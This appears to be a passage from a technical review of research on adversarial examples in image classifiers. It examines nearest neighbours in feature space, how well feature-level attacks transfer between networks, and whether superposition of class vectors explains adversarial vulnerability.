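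Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, found the same contrast. For each attacked image, they pooled the training images of its true class and of the wrong class the network gave, then counted how many of its nearest neighbours in that pool came from each class. They compared four attacks on two MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network.

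| What the attack keeps small | Average Euclidean length on CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours in the late hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any value (PGD) | 1.46 | Almost all from the wrong class |
| Number of changed pixels | 2.19 | Slightly more from the wrong class |
| Sum of all changes | 0.29 | Often more from the true class |
| Euclidean length | 0.21 | Often more from the true class |

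We can't conclude from the neighbour counts that different attacks move images in different directions through feature space, because the attacks also differ in where they stop. The pixel-count attack changes one pixel at a time until the label flips, and the last two attacks search for the smallest change that works, so all three end near the boundary. PGD goes well beyond it. At the boundary we would expect a mixture of neighbours, whatever the direction. To compare directions, one would have to lengthen the shorter perturbations until they ended as far past the boundary as PGD's, and then count the neighbours again.

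For the two attacks with the shortest perturbations, the nearest neighbours in the late layers often belonged to a different class from the one the network predicted. So the nearest training images in feature space don't fully determine where the decision boundary is, even one layer before the output.

Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve*, measured distances to class means instead. They collected the activations of all the internal neurons of a CIFAR-10 network for 1,000 clean images and 1,000 attacked ones. The attacked images were closer to the mean of their target class than images of other classes were, but farther from it than clean images of that class. The study used only one attack, which changes a small number of pixels strongly. Because it pooled all the layers, the in-between position may reflect a mix of early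 layers, where the attacked images had barely moved, and late layers, where they had moved a lot.

When *The Odds are Odd* added random noise to an attacked image, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other class, though not enough to restore the correct label. This suggests that the attack had not moved the image deep into a region full of target-class images, where noise should not favour the original class. The paper describes the attacked image as lying in a narrow cone, surrounded by its true class.

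Only one of these experiments used a neighbour as the target of an attack. Papernot and McDaniel chose the image from another class whose first-layer features were closest to those of the attacked image, then changed the attacked image until its first-layer features resembled the neighbour's. This attack fooled their neighbour-based classifier on 19.6% of MNIST digits at a limit of 0.3 per pixel and on 70% of house numbers at a limit of 0.1. The iterative attack on the plain network fooled the same classifier on more than 80% of images in both datasets, with smaller limits.

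The successful images also looked different from ordinary adversarial examples. In those the paper shows, the digit is ambiguous or has visibly become the wrong digit. A perturbation that really follows a nearest sample in an early layer is thus less effective and easier to see than an ordinary one, which counts against the nearest-sample account. But the first layer is close to pixel space, so the result may not apply to later layers.

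### Aiming at one image or at a whole class

Attacks on later layers can target the features of a single image or of a whole class. Three papers from one group tested both kinds by making perturbations on one network and trying them on another. They report targeted success, the share of images that the second network assigns to the chosen class.

In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues moved an image's features in one hidden layer toward those of one target-class image. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from a DenseNet-121 reached 75% targeted success on a ResNet-50, compared with 43% for the best attack on the output layer. On ImageNet the advantage almost vanished. They suggested that the average of many target-class examples might be a better target.

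In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) aimed at the target class as a whole rather than its average. They trained a small extra network to estimate the probability that a set of hidden-layer features came from the target class, and the attack raised that probability. In the same year, they extended the method to several layers at once in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability*. All the figures below are for ImageNet perturbations made on a DenseNet-121 and tested on a ResNet-50.

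| Target in feature space | Targeted success | Best output-layer attack in the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| One image (2019) | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Class distribution, one layer (2020) | 18.1% | 2.2% |
| Class distribution, one layer, plus distance from the original features (2020) | 30.9% | 2.2% |
| Class distributions in five layers, plus the output layer (2020) | 50.1% | 4.7% |

The size limits were similar, at 0.07 per value for the first row and 16/255, or 0.063, for the others. The second row is the fairest comparison with the first, because the attacks in later rows also gain from pushing the image away from its original features or from using more layers. In that comparison, aiming at the class was about seven times as successful as aiming at one image.

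The position of a class in feature space therefore seems more consistent across networks than the way to reach it by imitating one of its images. But this is not a fair test of the nearest-sample account. The 2019 attack used the target image from a small library whose features were furthest away, not nearest. The extra network in the 2020 attacks is also a classifier with its own gradient, which need not point toward the class mean. None of the three papers compared the nearest image, the furthest image and the class mean in the same layer.

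The last column may be the most relevant to ordinary perturbations. In pixel space, neither the direction from an image to its nearest target-class neighbours nor the direction between the class means depends on the network. If ordinary perturbations closely followed either direction, a perturbation that moved an image into the chosen class on one network should often do so on another. On ImageNet this happened less than 5% of the time, which suggests that much of an ordinary ImageNet perturbation depends on the particular network, presumably through its Jacobian. The low rate doesn't rule out a weak shared component, because it could also arise if the second network's boundary is further away.

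In the 2019 paper, the layers whose perturbations transferred best between networks tended to move images further along the first two principal components of the data, even though the total change in pixels was smaller. Mouton found that very little of an ordinary perturbation's length lies along these high-variance directions. The part of a perturbation that transfers may therefore be unusually rich in coarse patterns, although the 2019 paper describes its analysis as inconclusive.

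### When class vectors overlap

Neural collapse requires enough dimensions to spread the classes evenly. The thousand ImageNet classes need 999 dimensions, but the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has only 512, so some class vectors must overlap more than they would in a full collapse. This is a case of superposition, and it causes interference, meaning that activating one feature partly activates others.

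*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) is a later version of the 2025 work on superposition that derived the adversarial direction from a network's weights. In its artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the evidence for $k$ classes into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $k$. Its Jacobian is a fixed matrix, so the best perturbation from one class to another is the same for every input.

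We can work this out for four classes in two dimensions. Let the class vectors be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, and let each input value add its own class vector to the hidden layer. The best direction from class 1 to class 2 changes each input value in proportion to the dot product of its class vector with $w_2 - w_1 = (-1, 1)$. The result is

$$(-1,\; 1,\; 1,\; -1)$$

The perturbation lowers the evidence for class 1 and raises it for class 2, as expected, but it changes the evidence for classes 3 and 4 just as much. Half of its squared length therefore lies in input values unrelated to either class 1 or class 2, and its cosine with the direction $(-1, 1, 0, 0)$ is 0.71.

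This makes adversarial examples possible. The network's score for class 1 is the first input value minus the third, and its score for class 2 is the second minus the fourth. Take the input $(0.6, 0.4, 0, 0)$, whose correct class is 1. The attack changes the first three values by 0.07 each, giving $(0.53, 0.47, 0.07, 0)$. It can't lower the fourth because input values can't be negative. The scores are now 0.46 for class 1 and 0.47 for class 2, so the network classifies the input as class 2, even though it still has the most evidence for class 1.

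In trained networks of this kind, PGD perturbations had an average cosine of 0.97 with the predicted direction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. These are the highest cosines in this literature, but the network is linear and the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD follows the gradient of a loss built from the same scores, so the two directions were almost certain to align. A more convincing result is that Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes.

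They also varied which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their class vectors differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When correlations linked all the classes in a fixed cyclic order, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. Because the correlations are a property of the whole data distribution, this result favours the global-difference account. But the independent case shows that the data sometimes don't fully determine the direction, which then depends partly on the random starting weights.

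### From toy models to image networks

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on four image datasets, with a narrow layer of $m$ dimensions just before the last layer. For each attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they measured how much every other class's vector overlapped with $w_t - w_s$ and how strongly the pixel perturbation pushed that class's score. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two measures across these other classes was 0.89 with $m = 2$, 0.59 with $m = 5$ and 0.16 with $m = 10$. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with $m = 20$ to 0.34 with $m = 100$.

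The Jacobian formula helps to interpret these correlations. For a small perturbation $\delta$ that follows the gradient, the push on the score of class $c$ is proportional to

$$w_c^\top J(x)\,\delta \;\propto\; w_c^\top J(x)J(x)^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

The overlap is the same expression without $J(x)J(x)^\top$. A high correlation means this matrix changes the class part very little, so the features move roughly along $w_t - w_s$, as in the two-pixel example. Two networks with the same correlation could still have perturbations in completely different pixel directions.

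The low correlation with 10 dimensions is also consistent with the theory. If ten class vectors are spread as evenly as in neural collapse, each of the other classes overlaps equally with $s$ and $t$, so its overlap with $w_t - w_s$ is zero and there is almost nothing to correlate. Interference between class vectors therefore explains little about the direction of adversarial perturbations in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with hundreds of dimensions in its last hidden layer. Interference between other features in earlier layers could still matter, but those features are harder to identify.

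Narrowing the layer also lowered the CIFAR-10 transformers' accuracy on clean images, from 89% with 10 dimensions to 59% with 2. ResNet-50 networks, whose accuracy stayed more stable, showed the same rise in overlap as the layer narrowed.

The class vectors were arranged similarly in networks with different random starting weights, and "cat" was closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. So the class part of the direction seems to reflect how whole classes are related in the data, not just chance in one training run.

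Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had a similar effect. As the penalty rose, the effective number of feature dimensions fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularisation may create adversarial vulnerability in this way. But the correlation measures the structure of the perturbations, not their size, so it doesn't show that the networks became easier to fool. Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation made perturbations larger on handwritten digits.

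*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* studied how vulnerable networks are to adversarial perturbations, using toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. When fewer features were active at once, the networks stored more features in superposition and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training had the opposite effect, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as adversarially trained ones.

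For a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the paper could test only whether robustness reduces superposition. Sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a few features at a time, made smaller errors on more robust networks. The authors take this as a sign of less superposition and know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks ignore many faint patterns, which could make their activations easier to approximate however the remaining features are arranged.
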